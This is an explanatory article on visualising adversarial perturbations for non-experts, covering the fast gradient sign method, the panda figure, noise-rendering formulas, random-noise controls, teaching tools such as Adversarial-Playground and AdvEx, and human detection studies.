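# Showing adversarial perturbations to non-experts: noise pictures, image comparison and confidence charts

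## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why is it hard to show?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, someone alters a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised the panda now labels it a gibbon. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the first such images.

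People who explain these attacks to non-experts mostly use three displays. A noise picture shows the perturbation alone, usually brightened many times over. An image comparison puts the original and altered images side by side. A confidence chart is a bar chart of the model's confidence score for each possible answer, before and after the change. Readers need to know what the numbers behind each display are to understand what it can and cannot convey.

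### Images, classifiers and scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue light. MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides describe this as three overlaid grids, or channels. The example photograph in Stanford's CS231n lecture slides, *Image Classification* (2025), is 800 by 600 pixels, so it contains 800 × 600 × 3 = 1,440,000 numbers. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, value by value, so it contains just as many numbers. Some of them are negative and can't be shown directly as colours, so anyone drawing a perturbation must first decide how to convert its values into colours.

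An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each possible class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes this function as $F(x) = y$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ is the list of scores. The last step, the softmax function, puts every score between 0 and 1 and makes the scores add up to 1. These are the confidence scores, and the class with the highest one becomes the model's label for the image. Because the total is fixed, raising one class's score lowers the combined score of the others. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an even split would give each class 0.1%.

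### How large is a change?

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would prove nothing, so researchers cap the perturbation. They usually do this in one of two ways:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $i$ runs over all the colour values. The L-infinity distance, on the left, is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner compare it to a budget in which each pixel may change by up to a limit, with no restriction on how many pixels change. The L2 distance, on the right, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the total amount of change. The perturbation size, ε (epsilon), is the limit on the distance, and it is an L-infinity limit unless a study specifies otherwise.

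L-infinity and L2 distance can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Raising every value in the 800-by-600 photograph by one step out of 255 gives an L-infinity distance of 1 and an L2 distance of √1,440,000 = 1,200. Changing only one colour value in one pixel, from 0 to 255, gives a distance of 255 by both measures. The single-pixel change is therefore 255 times as large as the other by L-infinity, but only about a fifth as large by L2.

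Neither distance measures what a person notices. As *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, a slight rotation of an image is almost invisible to people but very large by these measures, because nearly every pixel changes value. A small change to a few important edges can be obvious to people but small by these measures. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance they use matches human perception perfectly. A small ε is therefore a stand-in for "people cannot see it", and it works well when each value moves by a step or so, but less well as ε grows.

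An adversarial perturbation doesn't have to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues call this a common misunderstanding in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They used ε = 32, about an eighth of the full range and large enough to notice on a screen. In their experiment, 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then pressed a button for one of two classes. The perturbations influenced which button they pressed. The researchers had chosen an ε at which a person with unlimited time would still name the right animal, so the finding applies to brief viewing. The experiment also didn't involve teaching anyone about attacks. Perturbations with a much smaller ε are the ones that are hard to explain.

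### The fast gradient sign method

The attack that most introductions use comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is one line long:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The original image is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $\theta$ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The loss, $J$, is a number that measures how bad the model's answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, which is zero when that score is 1 and rises as the score falls. The gradient, $\nabla_x J$, shows how fast the loss would rise for a slight increase in each colour value, taken separately. Engineers use gradients during training to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, but the attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts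 the image to raise it.

The sign function then keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, giving +1 where raising the value would increase the model's error and −1 where lowering it would. Multiplying by ε sets how far each value moves. If ε is one level on the 0–255 scale, a colour value of 120 becomes 121 or 119. A value already at 255 can't go any higher. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes how attack programs reset anything outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

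The method can discard the sizes because the L-infinity limit gives every value the same allowance. The attacker gains nothing by using only part of it, so each value moves the full distance in its harmful direction. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that would work.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny steps matter using a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$, while no single value changes by more than ε. At equal ε and equal average weight, the 800-by-600 photograph allows a shift about 470 times that of a 32-by-32 thumbnail. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels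 out, because its signs match those of the weights only about half the time. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to have the same weakness.

Theorists are still working out how small a perturbation can be. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with two classes and random weights. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, they proved that one gradient step flips such a network's answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical images, the L2 size of that step is on the order of the image's L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. For the photograph above, that is about 1/1,200 of the image's length, up to a constant factor. The theorem covers untrained networks, so it does not measure how vulnerable any product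 in use is.

### The panda figure

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their method with a row of three pictures joined by a plus sign and an equals sign. Each picture has a label and a score under it. The model was GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Panel | What it shows | Label and score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The original photograph | "panda", 57.7% |
| Middle, with ".007 ×" before it | The sign of the gradient, as coloured noise | "nematode", 8.2% |
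| Right | The altered photograph | "gibbon", 99.3% |

The middle score puzzles many people when they first see the figure. When the input is only noise, the model's top answer is "nematode", a kind of worm, at 8.2%. The other 999 classes share the remaining score of nearly 92%, so the model has no strong answer. The noise doesn't contain a worm, and the altered photograph isn't a blend of panda and worm.

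The argument depends on the outer scores, but they leave out a lot. Because scores add up to 1, the score for "panda" in the altered image is at most 0.7%, so the logarithmic loss described above rises from 0.55 to at least 4.96. The figure does not give the score for "gibbon" before the attack, so a reader cannot tell whether it was already the second most likely label or ranked far lower.

The panda figure contains all three displays. The middle panel is a noise picture. It shows the sign of the gradient, but the real change is only 0.007 times as large, so the amplification factor (how many times larger the perturbation appears than it really is) is about 143. The left and right panels make an image comparison, and the captions act as a confidence chart that shows only the top class for each image. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar layout slightly earlier, printing an original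 image, the difference magnified ten times and the altered image side by side.

On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. According to the caption, however, it matches the smallest such step after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers, so the scale must be wider. (If it ran from −1 to 1, one step would be about 0.0078.) In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later post for a data-science website, Goodfellow explains that the attack used finer-grained numbers than an image file stores, and that the change was too small to alter the published 8-bit picture. Elsayed and colleagues also note that a standard PNG file cannot hold it. Students comparing the two pandas on a screen therefore cannot see the change, because the published file does not contain it.

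Other attacks survive being saved. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change a file can record. People still cannot see the change in the saved picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues drew the panda figure for fellow researchers, and its caption mentions the elements of the gradient of the cost function without explaining them. The figure has since reached a much wider audience. In his post, Goodfellow rounded the scores to 60% and 99%, dropped the nematode, and captioned the noise "Tiny adversarial perturbation". This wording is much friendlier, but it puts the word "tiny" under a panel of vivid static and gives no amplification factor. OpenAI reused the example in an article introducing adversarial examples and described the perturbation as calculated to make the model classify the image as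 a gibbon. Taken literally, this description overstates the attack's control, because the printed formula moves the image away from "panda" without targeting any other class. To target "gibbon", the attacker would compute the loss for that label and change the image to reduce it, which is the version that Carlini and Wagner write out.

These slips happen because the subject itself is hard to show. People cannot see the change that affects the model, and making it visible does not make it intelligible. Elsayed and colleagues observe that people recognise no meaningful structure in the panda noise when it is magnified. Magnifying the change also misrepresents its size. Setting the two images side by side shows the change at its true size, but viewers may not find any difference. The remaining option is to report the effect on the scores, which leaves out the cause.

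### Who the non-experts are, and what studies measure

Whether any of this helps depends on who is looking, and the literature can call people with very different knowledge non-experts. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents AdvEx, an interactive teaching tool, and tests it on 12 novice learners, meaning people with a background in machine learning who have not studied attacks. Such a person knows what a class is, expects a model to return scores, and can probably work out that 8.2% among a thousand classes is weak. School pupils may never have heard that a classifier returns scores. Members of the public, such as drivers whose cars read road signs, might see the panda for half a minute in a news story, with no teacher to ask.

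So a confidence chart that works for novice learners could easily fail with pupils, who would first have to learn what the bars stand for. A plain pair of images might bore a computer science student who already knows that models make mistakes, but still teach a driver something new. You and colleagues had in mind learners who want to build safer models, and an untrained person who will never build one has less reason to work through a complicated screen.

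Researchers also mean different things when they report that a display "works". They may mean that people enjoyed it, learned from it, or can now predict when a model will fail. Enjoyment is the easiest to measure, since a questionnaire at the end of a session is enough, but people can enjoy a lesson without learning much. Knowledge means being able to state correctly what a perturbation is or how an attacker computes one. Predicting a failure requires more, because someone might define a perturbation perfectly and still expect random static of the same strength to make the model label the panda a gibbon, which it generally would not. To test prediction, researchers would show people new cases like this and ask them what the model will do.

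Trust, meaning how far someone is willing to rely on a system, is different again, because a change in either direction can be a mistake. A driver who sees the panda figure and stops trusting every camera in the car is generalizing from one classifier, attacked by someone with full access to its parameters. Another driver may see two identical pandas, dismiss the attack as a laboratory trick, and trust the car as before. A trust questionnaire would record a large effect for the first driver and none for the second, but it would not show whether either understood the attack.

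## How is the noise made visible?

Because a perturbation contains negative numbers, anyone who draws it has to choose a formula for turning its values into colours. Depending on the formula, the same perturbation can appear as a black square, brightly coloured speckles or a faint discolouration of the photograph.

For example, a pixel might have red, green and blue values of (120, 130, 90). If ε is 8 and the fast gradient sign method raises red and blue and lowers green, the altered pixel is (128, 122, 98). δ (delta) denotes the change, here (+8, −8, +8), and $k$ denotes the amplification factor.

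| Drawing | Formula | What the pixel becomes | What a viewer can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | $\lvert\delta\rvert$ | (8, 8, 8), nearly black | Whether each value rose or fell |
| Centred difference | $128 + k\delta$, with $k = 127/\epsilon$ | (255, 1, 255), bright magenta | The true size, unless the caption gives $k$ |
| Sign picture | $127.5 + 127.5\,\operatorname{sign}(\delta)$ | (255, 0, 255), bright magenta | Any difference in size, within or between pictures |
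| Heat map | $\sqrt{\delta_R^2+\delta_G^2+\delta_B^2}$, then a colour scale | 13.9, in whatever colour the scale assigns | Direction, and which colour channel moved |
| Overlay | $x + k\delta$, here with $k = 4$ | (152, 98, 122), a dull pink | Which part is photograph and which is perturbation |

### Absolute and centred differences

The absolute difference is the simplest way to draw the noise, and researchers still use it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), whose tests include a classifier of handwritten digits, shows a clean image, its attacked version and the absolute difference together. A value of 8 is about 3% of full brightness, so the difference usually needs brightening to be visible. Brightening can't show whether each value rose or fell. The changes (+8, −8, +8) and (−8, +8, −8) both come out as (8, 8, 8), even though the second would generally push the model towards the right answer instead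 of away from it.

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount, so the absolute difference is a uniform grey square, except where the gradient is zero or a value is already at 0 or 255. Most of the background in a picture of a handwritten digit is pure black, so a shape in the difference image may come more from the blacks and whites of the original than from the attack.

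Centring the difference on mid-grey keeps its direction. For each colour, grey means no change, lighter means up and darker means down. Szegedy and colleagues drew some of their perturbations this way, multiplying the difference by ten, adding 128 and clamping values outside the range. Their formula turns the example pixel into (208, 48, 208), a softer magenta. The magenta can mislead readers into thinking the pixel was painted that colour, when it only shows that red and blue went up while green went down.

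The factor of ten is fixed, so a reader can compare two pictures. A change of one level would give (138, 118, 138), which is close to grey. However, all changes above about 12 levels hit the clamp and look the same. If the factor is instead $k = 127/\epsilon$, the picture always fills the whole range. The factor is then 127 when ε is 1, about 16 when ε is 8 and about 4 when ε is 32. All three pictures would be equally vivid, although the largest change is 32 times the smallest.

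### When each picture gets its own scale

Most teaching code rescales the noise, usually without printing the factor. TensorFlow's tutorial on the fast gradient sign method, *Adversarial example using FGSM*, attacks a photograph of a Labrador. It draws one sign picture, then applies the perturbation at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. The same noise picture therefore represents three attacks, amplified 100, 10 and about 7 times. On the usual 0–255 colour scale, the weakest attack changes each value by just over 1 and the strongest by about 19. The tutorial warns that a larger ε makes the change easier to spot, but a student can't see that in the noise picture.

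A sign picture shows almost only eight colours, because each of the three channels is either fully on or fully off. It accurately shows the changes made by the fast gradient sign method, apart from their size. It is less accurate for an attack that takes many small steps and leaves some values nearly untouched, because a change of a tenth of a level looks as strong as a change of eight levels.

*Tutorial 10* of the UvA DL Notebooks, from a University of Amsterdam course, also draws the sign at full strength and labels the panel "Noise". Its attack moves each value by about one level out of 255, so the panel amplifies the change more than 100 times and makes it look drastic to students. The unamplified change raises an ImageNet classifier's error rate from 19.10% to 93.56%.

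Other code sets the scale from the data. An example in Foolbox's *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks* divides the difference by its own largest value and draws the result in a band around grey. The example pixel becomes roughly (179, 77, 179), and would be the same colour if ε were 1 or 32. A single outlier can also make the other changes hard to see. If one value moves by 40 and the rest by 2, the rest appear less than three levels from grey. University of Toronto's *Adversarial Examples*, a course page about handwritten digits, passes the noise to a plotting library without specifying a scale. The library maps the smallest value to one end of its colour range and the largest to the other, so "no change" has no fixed colour.

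Rescaling is reasonable when only the pattern matters, provided the author discloses it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients from several models and warns that their magnitudes can't be compared between models because they are normalised. A similar caption for a noise picture would give the amplification factor. An unamplified version beside it would help even more. At $k = 1$ the example pixel is (136, 120, 136), a grey with a barely visible tint, and the whole panel would look almost uniformly grey.

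### Heat maps and overlays

A heat map combines each pixel's three colour changes into one number and shows it as a colour, often from blue for small to red for large. With the fast gradient sign method the number is 13.9 nearly everywhere, so the map is nearly uniform. The map is more informative under an L2 limit, which lets the attacker change some pixels more than others. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) notes that such perturbations can appear to concentrate on the salient parts of an image.

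A heat map of the perturbation shows in red the regions that the attacker changed a lot. A viewer could easily confuse it with a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, since the two often share a colour scheme. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, prints chest X-rays with the second kind of map, before and after an attack, and marks the influential regions in red.

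It is understandable to confuse a picture of the noise with an attention-style map, because the two can look alike. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) defines one common map of this kind, the saliency map, as the absolute value of the gradient of the model's output, $\lvert\partial f/\partial x\rvert$. An attacker who takes a single step under an L2 limit changes each input value in proportion to the gradient of the loss. With the logarithmic loss, that gradient is the gradient of the correct class's score divided by the score itself, with the sign reversed. In this case, the sizes of the changes form the same pattern as the saliency map. With the fast gradient sign method, the two maps have nothing in common, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient value and the saliency map shows only its size.

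An overlay adds the amplified perturbation back onto the photograph, and AdvEx, the teaching tool from You and colleagues, animates a similar merging. The overlay shows where the image was changed. But because pixel values are clamped, white fur can't get lighter and black fur can't get darker, so the noise looks weaker on both than on mid-grey leaves. A viewer may also mistake the overlay for the image the model received, in which the noise was much fainter.

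*Smooth adversarial examples* magnifies the altered image instead of subtracting the original from it, and prints a magnified copy of the original beside the results of several attacks. Viewers need this copy to tell a perturbation from detail that magnifying would bring out anyway. The perturbation from one attack, which spreads its changes smoothly, stays invisible even when magnified.

### Does the picture look random?

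Most of these pictures look like the static on an untuned television, so viewers could easily conclude that any static, or a little dirt on the lens, would fool the model just as well. Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the noise picture and asks people what they think it means. The closest studies test whether people can detect alterations. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people from an online panel judged whether images were altered, and in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out the altered photograph from pairs of faces. This section's claims about misreading, including the confusion over size and heat maps, are therefore inferences from how the pictures are computed.

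The static is fully determined by the model and the image, so running the fast gradient sign method twice on the same photograph produces the same static. Goodfellow and colleagues give a clear example with a simple weighted-sum classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. A single pattern, made of the signs of the weights, works against every 3, and its negative works against every 7. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, the attack raises the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet people looking at the pattern can't readily see that it has anything to do with 3s and 7s, even though the model is simple enough to write down in full.

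A control display is the most direct way to correct the impression that the noise is random. A teacher takes the same photograph and, for every colour value, flips a coin to decide whether to add or subtract ε. Apart from clamping, this random noise has exactly the same size as the attack under both L-infinity and L2. The two noise pictures look much alike when drawn with the same formula, and the teacher puts the model's answer under each. If the model classifies the attacked photograph as "gibbon" but the one with random noise still as "panda", the difference can only come from how the changes are arranged.

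Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the main published comparison of this kind in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They looked for a small successful attack on each image and, if they found one, tried 2,000 random perturbations on the same image. They counted the random perturbations as successful if any of the 2,000 changed the label. These perturbations could be up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the attack, measured by L2 norm.

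| Test images | Colour values per image | Images with a successful attack | Random noise also works, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 model | 150,528 | 94.2% | not computed | not computed | 2.5% |
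| ImageNet, VGG19 model | 150,528 | 97.07% | not computed | not computed | 1.4% |

The random-noise columns show shares of the attackable images only, and the figures for the three smaller collections are medians over two-class problems. The published table has no column for noise the same size as the adversarial perturbation, which a classroom control would use. But noise up to twice that size almost never worked, even with 2,000 attempts, so a single draw at equal size should work even less often.

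The reason is geometric. To change the label, a perturbation has to move the image across the boundary between two classes. Near the image that boundary is roughly flat, so only movement straight towards it counts. In a space with $n$ dimensions, a random step typically moves about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in any given direction. For the ImageNet photographs that is about 1/388, so random noise ten times as large as the attack still covers only about a fortieth of the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary the chance of crossing it at random shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This fits the low figures for ImageNet, though those models also differ from the others in architecture and in having 1,000 classes.

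Older and smaller experiments had similar results. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits at about 16 times the strength of their attacks. The classifier still classified 51% of the noisy digits correctly, compared with 0% of the attacked ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* used random noise of equal size as a control and found it had minimal effect, but its models predict brain responses to images rather than assign labels.

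Training a network on random noise hardly prepares it for an adversarial attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misread 89.4% of attacked digits. Training it on attacked digits as well as clean ones reduced the figure to 17.9%, but training it with random additions and subtractions of ε instead reduced it only to 86.2%.

A control display can still fail if the teacher picks the wrong photograph. According to *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, X-rays near the model's decision threshold are more sensitive to both random noise and attacks. Random noise might therefore also change the model's answer on an image it only just gets right. It would be safer to use an image the model recognises confidently and test it with several random draws of noise. Elsayed and colleagues used a cleverer control in their experiment on brief viewing, flipping the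 perturbation before adding it to the image. This keeps the perturbation's texture and strength but breaks the match between each change and the pixel it was computed for. In a classroom, this control would answer the objection that the attack is just a nastier-looking kind of noise.

A further panel could show the reverse case. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) computes perturbations that are obvious to people but don't change the model's prediction. As the perturbation grows to the size of the image content, objects disappear into colour noise, while the model keeps its original label with a confidence score of about 1. Showing such an image next to the panda would make it hard to believe that more visible noise disrupts the model more.

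### Perturbations that look like something

Whether a perturbation looks like static depends largely on whether the model has gone through adversarial training, the practice on attacked images described above. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that perturbations against adversarially trained models tend to produce prominent features of another class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, compare images adjusted to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the result is a grainy version of the original, while with an adversarially trained one it resembles the chosen class. They found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, so the effect isn't limited to one training method.

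The likely explanation is that a model trained to keep the right answer under every small change can't rely on faint patterns scattered over thousands of pixels, because an attacker could reverse them within the allowance. It has to rely on features that survive, such as edges and larger parts of objects, so the gradient points to those features and the attacker has to alter them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) illustrates this with images sampled from those each model assigns to a given class. To people, samples from non-robust models are indistinguishable from fine-grained noise, while samples from highly robust models show textures, recognisable parts of objects and coherent patches of colour.

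The published pictures of this effect use changes large enough for a person to notice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, concludes that adversarial examples for robust models "do not look like meaningless noise", but its illustration uses a much larger ε than the one used in training. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) also relies on a large ε. Attacking ordinary models in the same way produces no class-related changes, so the contrast between robust and ordinary models is real.

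Some researchers go further and object to calling any of it noise. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) argues that perturbations in general contain characteristics people can recognise, that these characteristics deceive the network, and that adversarial training merely removes the clutter covering them. This is hard to reconcile with the panda noise, which looks meaningless to people even when magnified, unless "recognisable" means recognisable after further processing. That distinction makes no difference to an untrained person looking at a printed panel, who can only go by what is visible in it.

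The word "noise" therefore has two meanings. To an engineer it usually means something random, and to most other people something that looks or sounds like static. A perturbation against an ordinary classifier looks like static but isn't random, and one against a robust classifier may not even look like static. The Amsterdam tutorial calls it "carefully constructed noise" and shortly afterwards "a little noise", and a reader who remembers only the second phrase will have the wrong idea. "Calculated change" would be a safer label for the panel. Using a prettier perturbation from a robust model instead would create a different risk, because viewers could think the attacker had painted a faint gibbon over the panda.

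## What do people see when the two images are compared?

Designers can put the two pictures side by side, alternate them in the same place, or show one picture with a slider that raises ε, the limit on the perturbation. The pixels are the same in each format, but viewers have to use their eyes and memory quite differently.

### Side by side, in place, or on a slider

People can't look closely at two pictures at once, so someone comparing side-by-side images studies a patch of fur in one, remembers it, and then checks the same patch in the other. People remember the gist of a scene well but its fine texture badly. They would notice a missing ear, but not a shift of one level in each of 150,000 colour values. The viewer therefore concludes that the two pictures are the same. The display is also meant to convey that they differ, but the viewer has to take that on trust.

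Viewers need to remember much less when the two images are switched in place. If the second image replaces the first instantly, any differences flicker and attract the eye. But there must be no gap between the images. In the 1990s the psychologist Ronald Rensink and his colleagues alternated photographs that differed in one sizeable detail, with a brief blank screen in between. People often needed many alternations to find the detail, but found it quickly without the blank. Psychologists call this failure to notice changes change blindness. A web page that flashes white while it loads the second image would cause the same problem. Lossy compression can also mislead viewers, because saving one image as a JPEG can change colour values more than an attack with ε = 1 does, and the viewer would then see flicker from the compression.

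Switching between the two images also makes people more sensitive to the change than they would be in daily life, where they see an attacked picture without the original. Seeing a shimmer during the switch therefore doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the attack.

A slider for ε lets viewers look for two thresholds, the value at which the model's label changes and the value at which they first see the noise. If the label changes first, they see for themselves why the attack is a problem. With the fast gradient sign method, the slider only scales a fixed noise pattern, so updating the display takes little computation. A multi-step attack must be recomputed at each setting.

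People are poor at noticing gradual change, so someone who drags a slider slowly may see the noise later than someone who jumps straight back to zero. A wide range also makes small changes harder to explore. On a slider that runs from 0 to 255, the values from 0 to 8 take up about 3% of the track, and the rest shows pictures that anyone would recognise as damaged. No published study appears to have tested side-by-side images, switching and sliders against one another with learners.

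### Adversarial-Playground

*ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017) describes an early teaching tool that combines side-by-side images with a slider for attack strength. The tool is a web application that attacks a small image classifier while the user waits. Norton and Qi modelled it on TensorFlow Playground, a website where students experiment with neural networks, and believed it was the first visualization platform to show how adversarial examples are made and how they fool a network.

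The images are handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels. The user picks an attack from a menu, sets its strength with the slider, and chooses a starting digit and, for some attacks, the wrong answer the model should give. The original digit appears with a bar chart of the model's scores for the ten possible digits. After the user clicks a button, the altered digit appears with its own chart. In the published screenshot, the model classifies an altered 6 as a 5.

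The tool offers the fast gradient sign method and two versions of the Jacobian Saliency Map Approach, or JSMA. JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels rather than small changes to all of them. It looks for the pair of pixels that would most push the model towards the chosen wrong answer, changes them, and repeats until the label flips or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. This limit is an L0 distance, which counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changed. "Strength" means ε for the fast gradient sign method, but for JSMA it presumably means the share of pixels that may change.

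Checking every pair of pixels is slow, so Norton and Qi wrote a faster version in which one pixel of each pair must come from a shortlist of the most influential ones. They ran both versions on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The results below are for a shortlist of 15% of the pixels.

| Limit on changed pixels | JSMA succeeds | Faster version succeeds | JSMA, seconds per digit | Faster version, seconds per digit |
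|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (78 pixels) | 65.8% | 61.3% | 0.606 | 0.414 |
| 15% (118 pixels) | 82.4% | 81.6% | 0.745 | 0.473 |
| 20% (157 pixels) | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0.807 | 0.483 |
| 25% (196 pixels) | 87.9% | 87.1% | 0.803 | 0.484 |

On these figures, the new version is about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, less than the twofold speedup claimed in the abstract. The other experiment measured how long users wait. The average wait fell from 4.8 seconds to 3.3 when the user's browser, rather than the server, drew the pictures.

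The paper reports no other measurements. Norton and Qi state that the tool "enables non-experts to compare examples visually" and to understand why an attack can fool a classifier, but they didn't test it with learners. By their timings, a person who moves the slider and clicks has to wait three seconds for the new digit, then compare it with the previous attack from memory, so the slider doesn't give the continuous view described above.

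Norton and Qi also chose digits for speed. They considered colour photographs from CIFAR and ImageNet but rejected them because attacks on larger images take longer to compute. They listed adding more image collections and models hardened against attack as future work.

### When the images look identical

AdvEx's developers, You et al., later criticised Adversarial-Playground. They argue that showing an adversarial image beside its original is ineffective when the two look identical, as they usually do. They also argue that the changes to the black-and-white digits are so visible that they could give learners a "false sense of security" about telling attacked images from clean ones. They cite no experiment for either point.

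Two identical-looking pictures are useless if a learner is supposed to find the perturbation. But if the aim is to show that a model can change its answer when a person would not, the pictures need to look identical and the model's labels need to be shown with them. Adversarial-Playground printed both the labels and the scores.

People can fail to see any difference that tells them which image was attacked. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, a 2019 paper discussed below, measured how often people preferred an attacked image, where 0.5 is the ideal score for an attacker. A many-step version of the fast gradient sign method scored 0.497 at its usual low strength. However, someone could see a difference and not mind it, so preference isn't quite the same as detection.

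A sceptical viewer may suspect that the teacher has shown the same file twice. They would be right about the panda, because the published file is not precise enough to record the change. Adversarial-Playground offered a modest remedy by displaying the value of any pixel the viewer pointed at. A viewer who finds 120 in one picture and 121 in the other has evidence of a difference they can't see. Switching between the two pictures in the same position can provide similar evidence for larger changes.

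Comparing the images still doesn't explain the model's mistake. You et al. interviewed three teachers while designing AdvEx, and one said that people can see differences between the images, but "it remains unclear why the model misclassifies them." This problem applies whether or not the changes are visible. You et al. add that one pair of images can't show how an attack affects a whole collection, and they designed AdvEx to show the effects on both individual images and the collection.

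### When the changes are obvious

The part of the second criticism that concerns pictures is correct. A digit has only 784 pixels, so JSMA at its 10% limit can change up to 78 of them, many on or around a thin pen stroke. The fast gradient sign method also makes visible changes to digits. The attack on 3s and 7s described earlier moved each pixel value by about 64 levels, enough to turn a black background speckled grey.

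*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, a psychology paper, tested people on attacked digits and found that they could often work out which wrong answer the machine had given. It notes as a caveat that the attack had changed as many as 14% of the pixels, often in important parts of the image. People could therefore see much of what the attack had done.

The rest of the criticism is a prediction that people who spot altered digits will expect to spot altered photographs too. Researchers could test this by showing digits to one group and photographs to another, asking both groups how well they expect to do on new photographs, and then measuring how well they do. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but a survey by another team shows how wrong such confidence could be.

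### How often do people spot an attack?

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* mainly proposes a way of training classifiers, but it includes a survey of 330 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first saw two example pairs, each with a clean image and an attacked one. The attack was at ε = 8 in one pair and ε = 1 in the other, to show that some changes are hard to see. Participants then viewed 50 photographs of birds, one at a time, and said whether each was altered.

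The 50 images were ten photographs, each shown in a clean version and in four versions attacked at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale. All were 224 by 224 pixels. The attacks targeted either ResNet50 or DenseNet121, two common classifiers, depending on which version of the survey a person received.

| ε | What the paper reports about the answer "altered" |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | False-alarm rate plotted in a chart, with no number in the text |
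| 1 | People almost always missed the change |
| 2 | People performed poorly |
| 4 | A majority detected the change |
| 8 | Detection rates reached over 80% |

The high detection rate at ε = 8 is probably real, even though the false-alarm rate is missing. The false-alarm rate matters because four out of every five images were altered, so someone who answered "altered" every time would have detected every attack and been right on 80% of all the images. But at ε = 1 people almost always answered "not altered" for the altered images, and it would be strange if they had answered "altered" much more often for the clean ones.

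The survey tested single images, not pairs, so it can't establish how well a comparison display works. It more closely resembles coming across an attacked picture without the original, but participants had several advantages over someone in that position. They knew that attacks were present, had just seen two examples, and saw each bird five times, so they could remember a cleaner version. The paper concludes that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most model failures at ε = 8. This conclusion is too strong, because an operator at work isn't usually looking for faint grain and could notice it without knowing that it caused a mistake.

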